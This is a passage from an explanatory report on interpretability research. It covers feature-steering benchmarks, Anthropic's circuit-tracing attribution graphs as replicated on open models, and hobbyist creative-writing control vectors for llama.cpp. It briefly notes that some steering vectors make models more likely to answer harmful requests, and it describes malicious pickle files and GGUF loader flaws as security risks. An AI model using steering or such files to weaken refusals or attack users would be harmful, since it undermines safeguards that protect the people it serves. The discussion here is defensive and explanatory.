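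Fluency and helpfulness improved only slightly, and the model mentioned the tower a little less. Finding the same label in seven layers did not give Louapre seven independent ways to control the model. The features may be redundant, since those at layers 15 and 19 share several of their top texts. The search may also have missed the best combination because the scores were so noisy.

### AxBench: 500 concepts instead of one

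Results for a single landmark are weak evidence about steering in general. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) had already run a much broader test that January in *AxBench*. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B, from Neuronpedia's labels for the first Gemma Scope. For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 replies that included it, and they paired these with 72 that did not. Most of the methods they compared learned from these examples.

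To test steering, they gave each model ten instructions per concept and tried 14 strengths. Five instructions determined the best strength and the other five determined the score. They also tested whether each method could detect the concept in new text. The detection score is the probability that a method ranks a random text with the concept above one without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These are the averages over the four layers:

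| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Asking in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a new method by Wu and colleagues | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Dictionary feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Dictionary feature chosen using the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | Not possible |

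Prompting was clearly the best way to steer. Dictionary features did worse than a difference of means on both tests, even though dictionaries take vastly more compute to make. Features with the matching label were also far worse at detecting concepts than a classifier that only counts words.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the dictionaries because every concept came from the label of one of their features. If that label is wrong, the other methods still learn the concept from examples, but the feature is tested on a concept it never represented. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the poor results partly reflect poor labels, and add that Neuronpedia's labels often describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas.

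Bad labels can't be the whole explanation, though. When the researchers ignored the labels and chose the feature that best detected the concept in the examples, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering did not improve. This fits Arad and colleagues' later finding that features responding to a concept often have little effect on the output.

Louapre's score of 0.44 is more than twice AxBench's average for dictionary features, but he used a different model and judge. He also read the top texts of every candidate feature before choosing one, whereas AxBench measured roughly what happens when someone relies on a label that nobody has checked.

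### A response with better-chosen features

In May 2026, Mikkel Godsk Jørgensen and Lars Kai Hansen of the Technical University of Denmark published *Steering LLMs?*, a partial rebuttal. They replaced Neuronpedia's labels with ones based on human judgement, using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball". For each feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which the feature was active, and checked which tag this share predicted best.

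They kept only tags with at least 50 posts and features that passed a loose version of Arad and colleagues' output test. They then took the 50 best remaining matches on each forum, clamped each feature in Gemma 2 9B, and scored the replies as AxBench does. On several forums, the features scored about as well as AxBench's published LoRA result for this model, which was roughly 0.6. That is three to four times AxBench's figure for dictionary features, but prompting still did better.

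| | AxBench | Jørgensen and Hansen | Louapre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Labels | Neuronpedia | Tags written by users | Neuronpedia, checked by hand |
| Features | 500 per layer | The 50 best matches per forum | One, later eight |
| Rule | Addition | Clamping | Addition, then clamping |
| Steering score | 0.14 to 0.19 | About 0.6 on several forums | 0.44 with addition |
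| Did prompting win? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because they measure different things. AxBench measures how well a typical labeled feature steers, while Jørgensen and Hansen measure how well the best-matched features steer. A dictionary with thousands of features can do badly on the first measure and well on the second. When Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random features with Neuronpedia's labels, their results were close to AxBench's, which supports this reading. The features their method selected steered better than random ones even with the original Neuronpedia labels, so part of the gain came from picking better features, not from describing them better.

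Wu and colleagues write that they chose the steering strength in AxBench separately for each concept. Jørgensen and Hansen, however, say that AxBench used one value for all, and they also present their own separate choice for each feature as an improvement. The difference is that the newer study used more instructions to choose each strength, which should make the choice less noisy.

The comparison with LoRA is also weaker than it looks. The 0.6 was measured on AxBench's concepts, and the researchers did not retrain LoRA on the Stack Exchange topics. Those topics seem to be easier, since prompting scored higher on them than on AxBench's concepts, so LoRA might have scored higher on them too.

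The result also did not carry over to another model. Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well using Llama Scope, although Louapre had some success on the same model with Arditi and Chen's dictionaries. Those dictionaries may have worked better because they were trained on the chat model and partly on chats, but one Eiffel Tower feature is too little evidence to say.

Individual replies illustrate the scores. With an alcohol feature turned up, Gemma correctly translated "good evening" into French and then advised the user to drink responsibly, which scored 1.5 out of 2. With a China feature turned up, it was asked about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, and gave a guide to Beijing, which scored zero. The judge was sometimes clearly wrong, as when a feature for training made the model draw a house out of the word "hypertrophy" and the judge found no connection with training.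 Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for checking what a feature represents than for products.

### When steering beats an instruction

Prompting isn't always the most effective method. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, steered Gemma 2 models towards particular formats. For replies in lowercase letters, a direct instruction worked 80% of the time. Two dictionary features reached 91% and 92% without any instruction, and a difference of means reached 96%. Xie found the two features by comparing which features were active with and without the instruction. Their labels concerned such things as audio and punctuation, so a search for "lowercase" would have missed them. Results varied a lot between tasks. For replies in JSON, the difference of means succeeded 98% of the time and the best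 feature only 44%.

Xie also offers another remedy for the repetition that troubled Louapre. At a constant strength, a feature for reasoning made the model repeat a single word. Xie therefore reduced the strength as the reply went on:

αₜ = α / (1 + ωt)ᵏ

Here t counts the tokens written so far, and ω and k determine how quickly the steering strength falls. The strength started at several hundred and dropped to about 1 within eight or nine tokens. This was enough to start the model on a step-by-step solution, which it then finished with little further steering. With this schedule, a single feature did better than a difference of means on maths problems. The method suits behaviour that continues once it has begun. It would probably work less well for the Eiffel Tower, because an ordinary model is unlikely to keep returning to the tower after the steering fades.

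### What nobody outside Anthropic can repeat

Louapre reproduced the basic effect. Turning up one landmark feature made a chat model describe itself as the landmark and bring it into unrelated conversations. The model, the dictionary and his code are public, so others can rerun the experiment or try a different landmark.

He could not reproduce Golden Gate Claude. Claude 3 Sonnet and its dictionary are not public, Anthropic has not disclosed the layer, and the range of steering strengths it used broke Llama's output. It is also unclear how good the original was. Its reputation rests largely on conversations that users shared because they were funny, and the 24-hour demonstration ended long before AxBench existed. If someone had scored it on 400 ordinary prompts, many of its replies might have failed as well.

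Louapre suggests that Anthropic may have succeeded because it had a much larger model or an especially suitable feature. Outsiders can at least investigate the effect of size, because Gemma Scope 2 has dictionaries for five sizes of Gemma 3. A researcher could steer each model towards the same landmark and see whether the useful range of steering strengths widens with model size.

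## Circuit Tracer: shared graphs and joint replication

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the *attribution graph*, which traces how features led to a model's output on one prompt. The paper, published in March, used Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small research model, both closed. In May, Anthropic made the method much easier to repeat than the earlier Golden Gate Claude by releasing software that draws these graphs for open models. Neuronpedia made the software available in the browser.

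### How to build a graph

The software first replaces the model's MLP layers with transcoders, which imitate them imperfectly. The largest one that Ameisen and colleagues built for their research model chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. The software therefore adds back whatever the transcoders got wrong on the prompt being studied and shows these corrections in the graph as *error nodes*. The corrections guarantee that the rebuilt model gives exactly the original output, so this match is not evidence that the features are right.

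Next, the software runs the prompt and freezes the attention patterns, which determine how much each token reads from earlier ones, as well as the factors that rescale activations between layers. With these fixed, the direct effect of a feature s on a later feature t is a simple product:

A(s→t) = a_s × (d_sᵀ J e_t)

Here a_s is the activation of s, d_s is the direction that s writes, and e_t is the direction that t reads. J is the fixed linear map that carries information from s to t.

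Suppose a Texas feature receives an input of 6 from a Dallas feature, 3 from a feature for the word "state" and 1 from an error node. These are 60%, 30% and 10% of its total input. If the Texas feature supplies half the input to the output "Austin", and the Dallas feature supplies another 10% directly, the Dallas feature's total influence on "Austin" is 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.4. The software adds up paths of every length in this way. It uses absolute values, so a feature that makes "Austin" less likely also counts as influential.

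Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the software has to discard most of them. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which used Anthropic's released library, traced back from only the 7,500 most influential features. The software then prunes the graph, and its default settings keep the nodes that together account for 80% of the influence and the connections that account for 98%, according to the *circuit-tracer* package description on PyPI.

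The graph also depends on whether the transcoders are per-layer or cross-layer. On one of Ameisen and colleagues' example prompts, the average path from prompt to output had 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with a cross-layer one. Shorter paths are easier to read, but they can omit real steps. For a prompt about Copenhagen, the per-layer graph had a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder merged into features at layer 1. If the model builds up the concept over several layers, the simpler graph shows the wrong mechanism.

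### From Dallas to Austin

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) used the *circuit-tracer* library on Gemma 2 2B to repeat one of Anthropic's best-known results. Given the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continues with "Austin". It might produce this answer from a memorised link between the two cities, or through an intermediate step that identifies Texas as the state containing Dallas.

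Their shared graph on Neuronpedia has 26 selected nodes: three prompt words, 22 features and the output. They sorted 19 of the features into five groups. The Texas group has six features at the word "Dallas", from layers 4 to 20. Other groups represent the word "capital", the word "state", and a tendency to name a capital city next. The graph suggests that the model goes from Dallas to Texas, then combines Texas with the request for a capital to get Austin.

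To test this, Hanna and colleagues made a second graph with Oakland in place of Dallas and found its California features. They then ran the Dallas prompt again, multiplied the Texas features by −4, and set the California features to ten times their values on the Oakland prompt. They made these changes only in layers 16 to 21.

| Next word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | 0.441 | 0.087 |
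| Sacramento | Below 0.036 | 0.303 |

Damage to the model alone would be unlikely to make it name California's capital, so this result is good evidence that the features carry information about the state. It is weaker evidence that the model normally relies on the Texas features, because strongly amplified California features might produce "Sacramento" regardless of what the Texas features do.

Suppressing one group at a time helps separate these possibilities. Lin (2025) did this in the browser in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*. Suppressing the Texas group changed the model's answer to "Albany", the capital of New York, and suppressing the "capital" group changed it to "Texas". Each change removed one part of the answer and left the other, which a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not explain. Lin calls these results strong evidence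 but not proof.

### What the release added

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) credits the library to Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme. Decode Research, which runs Neuronpedia, built the browser version. Readers of the original papers could explore graphs that Anthropic had chosen, but they could not test those graphs or make their own.

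On Neuronpedia, anyone can type a prompt and get a graph within seconds. Users had made almost 5,000 by mid-June 2025, according to Lin, and more than 7,000 by August. From August they could steer features and groups from the graph, although prompts could have at most 64 tokens. Researchers who install the library themselves can study models of up to 14 billion parameters, and Gemma 2 2B runs on Google's free Colab service.

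The graph's web address stores the selected features and groups, so the Dallas link opens the graph with its makers' interpretation included. Readers can move features between groups or save their own version. Pointing at a feature shows its automatic label and the texts that activate it most strongly.

Researchers can also upload graphs made with other software, as long as they use a fixed file format. Goodfire shared a graph for GPT-2 small this way, and EleutherAI shared one for a four-layer model. Neuronpedia's *Upload Graph & Feature Details Instructions and Validators* requires the model's name, the prompt, and every node and connection. The creator, the software version, the transcoders' addresses and the pruning settings are optional. A file can therefore pass the site's automatic check without the information someone else would need to regenerate the graph.

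The common format also lets other people write tools for it. In 2026 Michael Kenney released one that loads any compatible graph and looks for recurring patterns of connections, using a method from systems biology.

### The joint study of August 2025

Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind reported on these efforts in *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*, which Neuronpedia hosts. By then, the method had three implementations besides Anthropic's original. Hanna and Piotrowski's library covered small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, EleutherAI had written a library called Attribute, and Goodfire had written its own code for GPT-2. Two of the original paper's authors had supervised Hanna and Piotrowski, so the EleutherAI and Goodfire versions are more independent checks on the method.

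The study concludes that the replications reproduced many of the original findings and produced graphs that generally made sense, though some parts were uninterpretable or missing. The Dallas result is one example. Another uses the Spanish prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al", which Gemma 2 2B normally completes with "baloncesto". Hanna and colleagues found separate features for basketball and for Spanish. When they reversed the Spanish features, the model continued in English, with "basket for the Boston Celtics". The participants admit that behaviour in small models is often less exciting than what Anthropic found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. These successes show that the method works on other models, but they don't show that Anthropic's account of Haiku is right.

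The results were less consistent on arithmetic. Earlier research found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using something like trigonometry. Instead of this structure, attribution graphs show what the study calls lookup-table features, which each handle certain combinations, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. The participants suspect that transcoders "shatter" the helix because their training rewards them for preserving information but not its geometry.

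The lookup features are more than artefacts, though. Ameisen and colleagues had asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 and suppressed the features for a first number ending in 6. This changed only the last digit of the answer, from 95 to 98. Both descriptions could be partly right if the graph breaks one general method into many special cases.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* found a similar difference. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had shown in 2023 that GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" using neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features and drew the graph for this sentence. The feature with the most influence on "18" activates on later dates, even one in Roman numerals, and promotes years above 60. But it can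 promote 62 even when the war began in 1790. Another feature has an effect only for starting years from 6 to 14.

Goodfire chose the features from a graph of a single prompt and then picked the clearest ones by hand, so it may have missed features that compare years more generally. It also reports a puzzle that this selection does not explain. The texts that activated the features most strongly suggested a general comparison, but the measured effects on the output hardly depended on the starting year.

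The study also compared types of transcoder, and Lin counts eleven tested across the four teams. Cross-layer transcoders did best, but per-layer ones were not dramatically worse. The main measure was the *replacement score*, the share of influence on the output traceable to the prompt rather than to error nodes. Adding a direct linear path to a per-layer transcoder improved its reconstruction but generally lowered this score on GPT-2, though such transcoders seemed to have some advantage on a small Llama model. Gemma Scope 2 offers both kinds, and the one with better reconstruction may not give the better graph.

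### Gemma 3 and attention

Chanin and colleagues announced in January 2026 that Neuronpedia could trace Gemma 3. The new version of the library works with any Hugging Face Transformers model once someone writes a short mapping for it, but the user still needs transcoders. Gemma Scope 2 provides these for every size of Gemma 3, so outsiders can now look for the richer behaviour that small models lacked. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to prompts with images, using new transcoders for the chat version of Gemma 3 4B.

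A more basic gap was that the graphs did not explain attention. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". Claude continues with "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but does not show why the model attended to that word. The reason is presumably that it also followed "Aunt". The method freezes attention before tracing begins, so it can follow information between tokens but cannot explain why the information took that path. The same problem made their graph of a multiple-choice question almost useless, since it showed that the model picked option B but not how it determined that B was correct.

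The Fudan group OpenMOSS addressed this by replacing attention layers as well as MLP layers with sparse, more interpretable parts. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes the version on Neuronpedia, which runs on Qwen3 1.7B and includes a new Dallas graph. For each attention feature, the site lists the pairs of features that made the model attend from one token to another. In the Aunt Sally example, a useful pair would be a feature for "Aunt" at the current word and one for "follows Aunt" at the earlier "Sally". So far, users can make these graphs on Neuronpedia only for this small model.

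### Errors, pruning and grouping

Error nodes have no inputs, so every path that reaches one stops there. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, the replacement score was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with per-layer ones, which means that 63% of the influence in the per-layer graph came from error nodes, which nobody can interpret. The problem is worst on unusual text, which is often what safety researchers care about. When Claude refused a malware request written in scrambled letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal.

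Pruning removes more of the explanation. Ameisen and colleagues pruned one graph at several thresholds and measured its completeness, which is roughly the share of the important nodes' inputs that the graph still explains:

| Threshold | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

The shared Dallas link uses a threshold of 0.6, so its first view is sparser than the default. In *CIRCUS*, Parekh (2026) measured the effect of such choices by pruning each graph in nine ways. For 50 prompts on Gemma 2 2B, two versions of the same graph shared on average a third of their combined connections. Parekh chose settings that differ in kind, some strict about nodes and others strict about connections, so ordinary users would probably see less variation. The connections that survived all nine settings still carried about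 81% of the total strength of the graph's connections. The choice of threshold should therefore have little effect on an explanation based on the strongest paths, but it may affect one that relies on a weak connection.

No threshold determines how to group the features. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groups they needed, so they grouped features by hand. Their "Michael Jordan" group includes a feature that activates more strongly on "synergy". In the Dallas graph, one feature from layer 20 is active at both "Dallas" and "is". Hanna and colleagues put it in the Texas group at "Dallas" but left it ungrouped at "is". Both decisions are defensible, but another researcher might have drawn a different diagram from the same numbers. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes an automatic way to form and label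 groups, which would at least make the choices repeatable.

### What a second researcher can check

Someone who opens the Dallas link can restore pruned nodes, read each feature's top texts, regroup the features and repeat the suppression test. Checking can also reveal mistakes in the write-up. Hanna and colleagues say they used cross-layer transcoders with 2.5 million features, but Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracer* lists the linked graph under Gemma Scope's per-layer transcoders. The prompt in the heading of their probability chart also differs from the one in the text. Neither discrepancy casts much doubt on the result, especially since Lin got similar answers, but anyone who wants to match the published figures exactly would have to work out which transcoders and prompt wording produced them.

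*Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) found that removing a single feature from a cross-layer transcoder usually had no effect on the output, because other features played much the same role. On Gemma 2 2B, an average of only about 185 features per graph had any effect when removed alone. A researcher who removes one Texas feature and still gets "Austin" therefore has not refuted the graph, and has to suppress the whole group of Texas features to test it. Since this test depends on the same human grouping it is supposed to check, it is worth repeating with a different grouping.

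Successful tests are also fairly coarse. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed several features at once and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. When they made the same change in the rebuilt model and the original, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged over subsequent layers. A correct prediction about the final answer therefore does not confirm every step in between.

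The graph covers only one prompt. It can show how the model got from Dallas to Austin, but not how the model stores facts about states in general or how many other prompts the graph's creator tried first. Another researcher can replace Dallas with Houston or Miami and see whether similar groups appear. This isn't possible for the Claude 3.5 Haiku graphs that Neuronpedia also displays, because only Anthropic can run that model with its transcoders.

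## Creative-writing control vectors on Hugging Face

Hobbyists also share steering vectors, which they call control vectors. Since 2024, a Hugging Face user called jukofyork has published control vectors that make chat models write plainer prose, more dialogue or darker plots. They are meant for people who run open models on their own computers and want better stories.

### From repeng to llama.cpp

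The hobbyist method comes from *Representation Engineering*, a 2023 paper by researchers at the Center for AI Safety and elsewhere. Theia Vogel turned one of its techniques into a Python library, repeng, and introduced it in the vgel.me post. Vogel's example code makes an honesty vector for Mistral 7B and applies it at 13 of the model's layers. To build the prompts, the code cuts off each of about 300 simple facts at many points and begins each prompt with an instruction to pretend to be an "honest" or an "untruthful" person.

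The wording of the contrasting phrases matters. For a vector about psychedelic drugs, Vogel contrasted "high on psychedelic drugs" with "sober from psychedelic drugs", because "sober" alone would have brought alcohol into the vector. Vogel also made a creativity vector and asked the model for a story about an idol. Without the vector, the model wrote about a pop group, and with it, the model wrote about worshippers in white robes. Vogel preferred the second idea but didn't much like the prose.

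In 2024 llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers, also began to accept control vectors. They come in GGUF files, the format that the program uses for models, with one vector for each layer. As llama.cpp's *llama : add support for control vectors* shows, the program multiplies each file's vectors by the strength the user has chosen, adds the files together, and then adds the total to the residual stream:

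x'_l = x_l + α₁v₁,l + α₂v₂,l + …

Here x_l is the activation leaving layer l, v₁,l is the first file's vector for that layer, and α₁ is the first file's strength, which llama.cpp calls a scale factor.

### How jukofyork makes a vector

jukofyork, in *creative writing control vectors v3.0*, offers eight axes. Three concern style: simple or ornate language, explicit or descriptive storytelling, and narration or dialogue. Four contrast a virtue with a dark trait: empathy with sociopathy, honesty with Machiavellianism, humility with narcissism, and compassion with sadism. The last runs from optimism to nihilism.

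Each axis needs three kinds of prompt. The baseline only tells the model that it is an author, in one of 2,500 wordings such as "Imagine you are a digital bard". The other two add a phrase for one end of the axis, for example an author "who writes in a direct, no-frills style" or one "who writes in a florid, embellished style". Every prompt ends with a request for a story. The 2,500 wordings, ten pairs of phrases and 11,835 story requests give about 300 million combinations. jukofyork runs the model on a random sample of these, as many as there are numbers in an activation.

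jukofyork then subtracts the baseline activation from the other two and looks for a direction along which both ends of the axis differ from it. The usual method looks for the largest gap between the two ends, which can be misleading. Suppose that along one direction the simple prompt moves the activation by −3 and the ornate prompt moves it by +3. Along another, the simple prompt has no effect and the ornate prompt moves it by +7. The squared gaps are 36 and 49, so the usual method prefers the second direction, although it has nothing to do with simple language. The products of the two movements are −9 and 0, so a method based on products picks out the first. jukofyork's method does this for all directions at once, using the eigenvectors of the matrix

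C' = (AᵀB + BᵀA) / 2

where the rows of A and B are the differences from the baseline for the two ends. jukofyork reports that the main eigenvector is the right one about 90% of the time. In the other cases, jukofyork combines several.

### De-bias files, and why opposites cancel

A model's normal style is rarely in the middle of an axis. In *A very quick test using wizard-lm-2:8x22b and temperature = 0*, jukofyork explains that the same strength in earlier versions had very different effects on models with naturally dark styles and on naturally cheerful ones. Version 3.0 therefore splits each axis into three files. The de-bias file moves the model to the midpoint, and the other two move it from there to either end.

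Suppose a model normally writes rather ornately. Simple prompts move its activation by −6 and ornate prompts by +2. The midpoint is −2, so the de-bias file contains −2, the simple file −4 and the ornate file +4.

| Files loaded | Total movement |
|---|---|
| De-bias | −2 |
| De-bias and simple | −6 |
| De-bias and ornate | +2 |
| Ornate alone | +4 |
| De-bias, simple and ornate | −2 |

The simple and ornate files are exact opposites, so loading both has the same effect as loading neither. Loading the ornate file alone moves this model twice as far as intended. The model card warns against both mistakes.

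Users can also combine axes, but at lower strengths. The sum of n equal-length vectors is √n times as long as one vector if they are perpendicular, and n times as long if they all point the same way. jukofyork therefore recommends a maximum strength between 1/n and 1/√n for each, which is 0.25 to 0.5 for four vectors. Some axes overlap despite efforts to word the prompts differently, and in *Great work!* jukofyork calls the results of combining them "very hit or miss". The same post proposes shrinking the steered activation back to its original norm, which other research has found to be only a partial fix.

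The main published test of version 3.0 is informal. jukofyork asked WizardLM-2 8x22B for a fantasy story set on the edge of a desert. Without vectors, the heroine made the desert bloom, and the story ended with hope and "the strength of a determined heart". With all eight de-bias files, she set out to rescue her brother from a sorcerer, and the story ended without revealing whether she succeeded. jukofyork then added the dialogue vector and thought it worked as intended. The three stories contain 1, 7 and 11 quoted passages, so most of the extra dialogue had already appeared with the de-bias files. With only one story per setting, this could easily be chance.

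Another user reported that the simple-language vector had completely solved the model's "purple prose problem". Nobody in the discussion compared the stories blind or measured whether the vectors made the model worse at other tasks, though the same user planned to run a knowledge test. In a more formal study of literary steering, *Activation Steering for Creative Estrangement* (2026), Vechtomova, French and colleagues made vectors for Llama 3.1 8B from contrasting texts inspired by the films of Tarkovsky and Lynch. They found that the model's writing became more literary within a moderate range of steering strengths.

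### Failures without an error message

Someone who uses these files incorrectly will usually still get a fluent story. llama.cpp can check that a file contains lists of numbers of the right length, but not that the numbers have the intended effect. For example, it accepts two opposite vectors even though they add up to zero and so don't steer the model at all.

The most serious failure the model cards mention can occur when users load several files. In *creative-writing-control-vectors-BETA-v0.2* (2024), jukofyork warns that llama.cpp versions from before 27 June 2024 load only the first vector if the files end at different layers. In the original code, when a file's length differs from that of the files before it, the program prints one line, stops reading, and returns the total so far. The next step treats only an empty result as an error, so the model starts normally with an incomplete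 set of vectors. Misspelling the second file's name has the same effect. Users can easily overlook the printed line among the other startup messages.

A newer version of the loader fixes both problems. It fills a shorter file's missing layers with zeros, and it rejects the whole set if any file fails to load. This version is in *common.cpp* in the llama.cpp package for Debian, a Linux distribution.

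A vector can also load correctly and do nothing. llama.cpp has separate code for each model family, and the code for each family needs a step that adds the vector. The developers forgot this step for Command R, according to the llama.cpp fix, which also repaired Qwen2. The seven models in jukofyork's *creative-writing-control-vectors-BETA-v0.1* include models from both families. In 2026 the developers had to add the step for Qwen 3.5 and several other models. Users can test for this problem by setting the vector's strength very high. If the model still writes normally, the program is probably not applying the vector.

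The strength can also be wrong. jukofyork meant the vectors in BETA v0.2 to work at a strength of 1.0, like those in v0.1, but forgot to rescale them, and noted on the card that the right starting point was 0.5. llama.cpp defaults to 1.0, so anyone who missed the note and kept the default applied double the recommended strength. The program can't detect this mistake, because some vectors do need a strength of 1.0 and others need more.

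The instructions can also go out of date. In December 2025, Debian's manual still used the model cards' format, which repeats an option for each vector and puts a space before the strength. In the 2026 manual, Debian's *llama-server*, the vectors must be in a single comma-separated list, with a colon between each file name and its strength. Some file names in version 3.0 already contain a colon, as in "mistral-large:123b", so users may have to rename those files.

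### Why a vector belongs to one model

Each model develops its own internal representation during training, so the same position in an activation can represent different things in different models. A direction for ornate language in one model is therefore usually meaningless in another, even if their activations have the same length. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B both have activations of 4,096 numbers, so llama.cpp would accept a Mistral vector for Llama despite the mismatch.

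The program checks only the length of a control vector. It is stricter about LoRA adapters, which are small files that hold the results of low-compute fine-tuning. The code in *llama adapter* compares the adapter's model family with the loaded model's and checks that every part has a matching name and shape. If something doesn't fit, the program stops and warns that the user may have the wrong base model. A similar check would be easy to add for control vectors if their files recorded the model they came from, though it wouldn't distinguish two models from the same family.

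A vector's effect also depends on which layers it is applied to, so two people can load the same file at the same strength and get different results. Activations tend to grow from layer to layer, so jukofyork scales the vector for each layer separately. The last layer's activations are often 10 to 100 times larger than the rest, and jukofyork leaves that layer out. The llama.cpp documentation that Debian distributes recommends applying vectors only above layer 10.

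Researchers have had some success in moving vectors between models by learning a translation. They run both models on the same text and find the matrix T that best predicts the second model's activations from the first's:

T = the matrix that minimises Σᵢ ‖T aᵢ − bᵢ‖²

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the two models' activations for the same text, and T v is the translated vector. This suggests that different models represent some concepts in similar ways, but the method requires running both models, and the translated vector still needs to be tested and have its strength set separately.

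For creative writing, it is simpler to make new vectors with the same prompts. In *gemma-3-control-vectors*, gghfez did this for two sizes of Gemma 3, using a modified version of jukofyork's code and a single H100 processor. When the nihilism vector was deliberately set too high, the 27B model answered a request for an uplifting story with one about a tired waitress and a child stacking plastic flamingos. *GLM-4.6-control-vectors* is gghfez's set for a third model. Other programs may also need new code. For example, ExLlamaV2 has no built-in support for control vectors, so *Creative Writing Control Vectors Integration for ExLlamaV2* provides a wrapper.

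### Vectors that fail or work in reverse

Even a vector loaded correctly into the right model may not work on every prompt. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, using multiple-choice questions about dozens of behaviours in Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. For each question, they measured how much the model's preference for the intended answer changed as they increased the vector's strength. They called a question anti-steerable if the preference fell. For some behaviours, nearly half of the questions were anti-steerable.

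An average can hide this variation. If a vector raises the preference by 2 on 60 questions and lowers it by 1 on the other 40, the average change is +0.8, which looks like a modest success. Part of the variation that Tan and colleagues found came from irrelevant details, such as whether the intended answer was option A or B. Many vectors still worked when the researchers changed the prompt, but some failed after ordinary changes. The same behaviours tended to be hard to steer in both models, so the problem was not just the choice of model.

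Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. They made vectors from seven types of prompt. Every type worked on average but often had the opposite of the intended effect on individual questions, and none was clearly best. Steering worked better when the differences between the paired training prompts pointed in similar directions. If the differences point in many directions, the model may have no single direction for the behaviour, and their average will suit few prompts. Makers can calculate this similarity before releasing a vector and could include it in the model card.

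These results may not apply directly to creative writing. Multiple-choice questions measure a change in one answer, while a story contains thousands of choices, so a vector that fails on some sentences may still make the whole story darker. jukofyork's large sample of prompts should also make the vectors less dependent on any one wording, but it only improves the estimate of the average direction, which doesn't help if different prompts need different directions.

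High steering strengths also tend to cause repetition and invented facts in longer texts such as summaries. Combining moderate steering with a written instruction balances control and quality better than either alone. For fiction, jukofyork similarly recommends loading only the de-bias files at first and asking for a dark or uplifting story in the prompt. Some steering vectors also make a model more likely to answer harmful requests, even when the vector's subject seems harmless.

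### What Hugging Face checks

Some files that store steering vectors can run code when loaded, even though the vectors themselves are only numbers. Pickle, a common Python format for saving data, can include instructions to call functions when someone opens the file. PyTorch, the most widely used library for training models, has traditionally saved its files in this format. An attacker could upload a file labeled as a cheerfulness vector that deletes other files or steals passwords when someone loads it. Recent versions of PyTorch block most such calls by default, but users can turn the protection off.

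Hugging Face developed the safetensors format to avoid this problem. A safetensors file has a header that lists the name, type, shape and position of each array, followed by the numbers in the arrays. The format has no way to store a function call. GGUF files also contain only data.

A data-only format doesn't protect users from bugs in the program that reads it. OSV's *CVE-2025-49847* (2025) describes a flaw in llama.cpp that let a malicious GGUF model write past the end of a block of memory while the program loaded the model's vocabulary. Control vectors have no vocabulary, so this flaw mainly affected people who downloaded whole models. OSV's *CVE-2026-52131* lists another flaw, in the code that reads GGUF files. Anyone who loads files from strangers should keep llama.cpp up to date.

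Hugging Face scans uploads for known malware and lists the functions that pickle files would call. It puts a "Safe" mark next to files, including the plain-text README in jukofyork's *creative-writing-control-vectors-v2.0*. The mark is about security, so a vector with the wrong sign, strength or model would pass the same scans.

Hugging Face reads some technical details from GGUF files. The page for version 3.0 lists the architecture as "controlvector" and the size as about 416,000 numbers, compared with 123 billion parameters for Mistral Large, one of the models that version covers. But the site's categories were designed for models and don't always suit vectors. For example, it wrongly lists gghfez's Gemma 3 vectors as "quantized", its term for compressed copies of a model.

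Download counts don't show whether a vector works. In November 2025, the Gemma 3 page showed 308 downloads in a month. jukofyork's *creative-writing-control-vectors-v2.5.1-EXPERIMENTAL*, which includes a vector that discourages the cliché "steeled", showed 60 a year earlier. Three days after releasing version 3.0, jukofyork said it already had nearly as many downloads as all the earlier versions combined.

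Hugging Face lists control vectors without independent testing. Uploaders choose their own tags, such as "control-vector", and write their own model cards. Neuronpedia also accepts single vectors without review. On either site, a careful user has to generate several stories with and without the vector and compare them without knowing which is which. A curated registry would have someone other than the maker test each vector before listing it.

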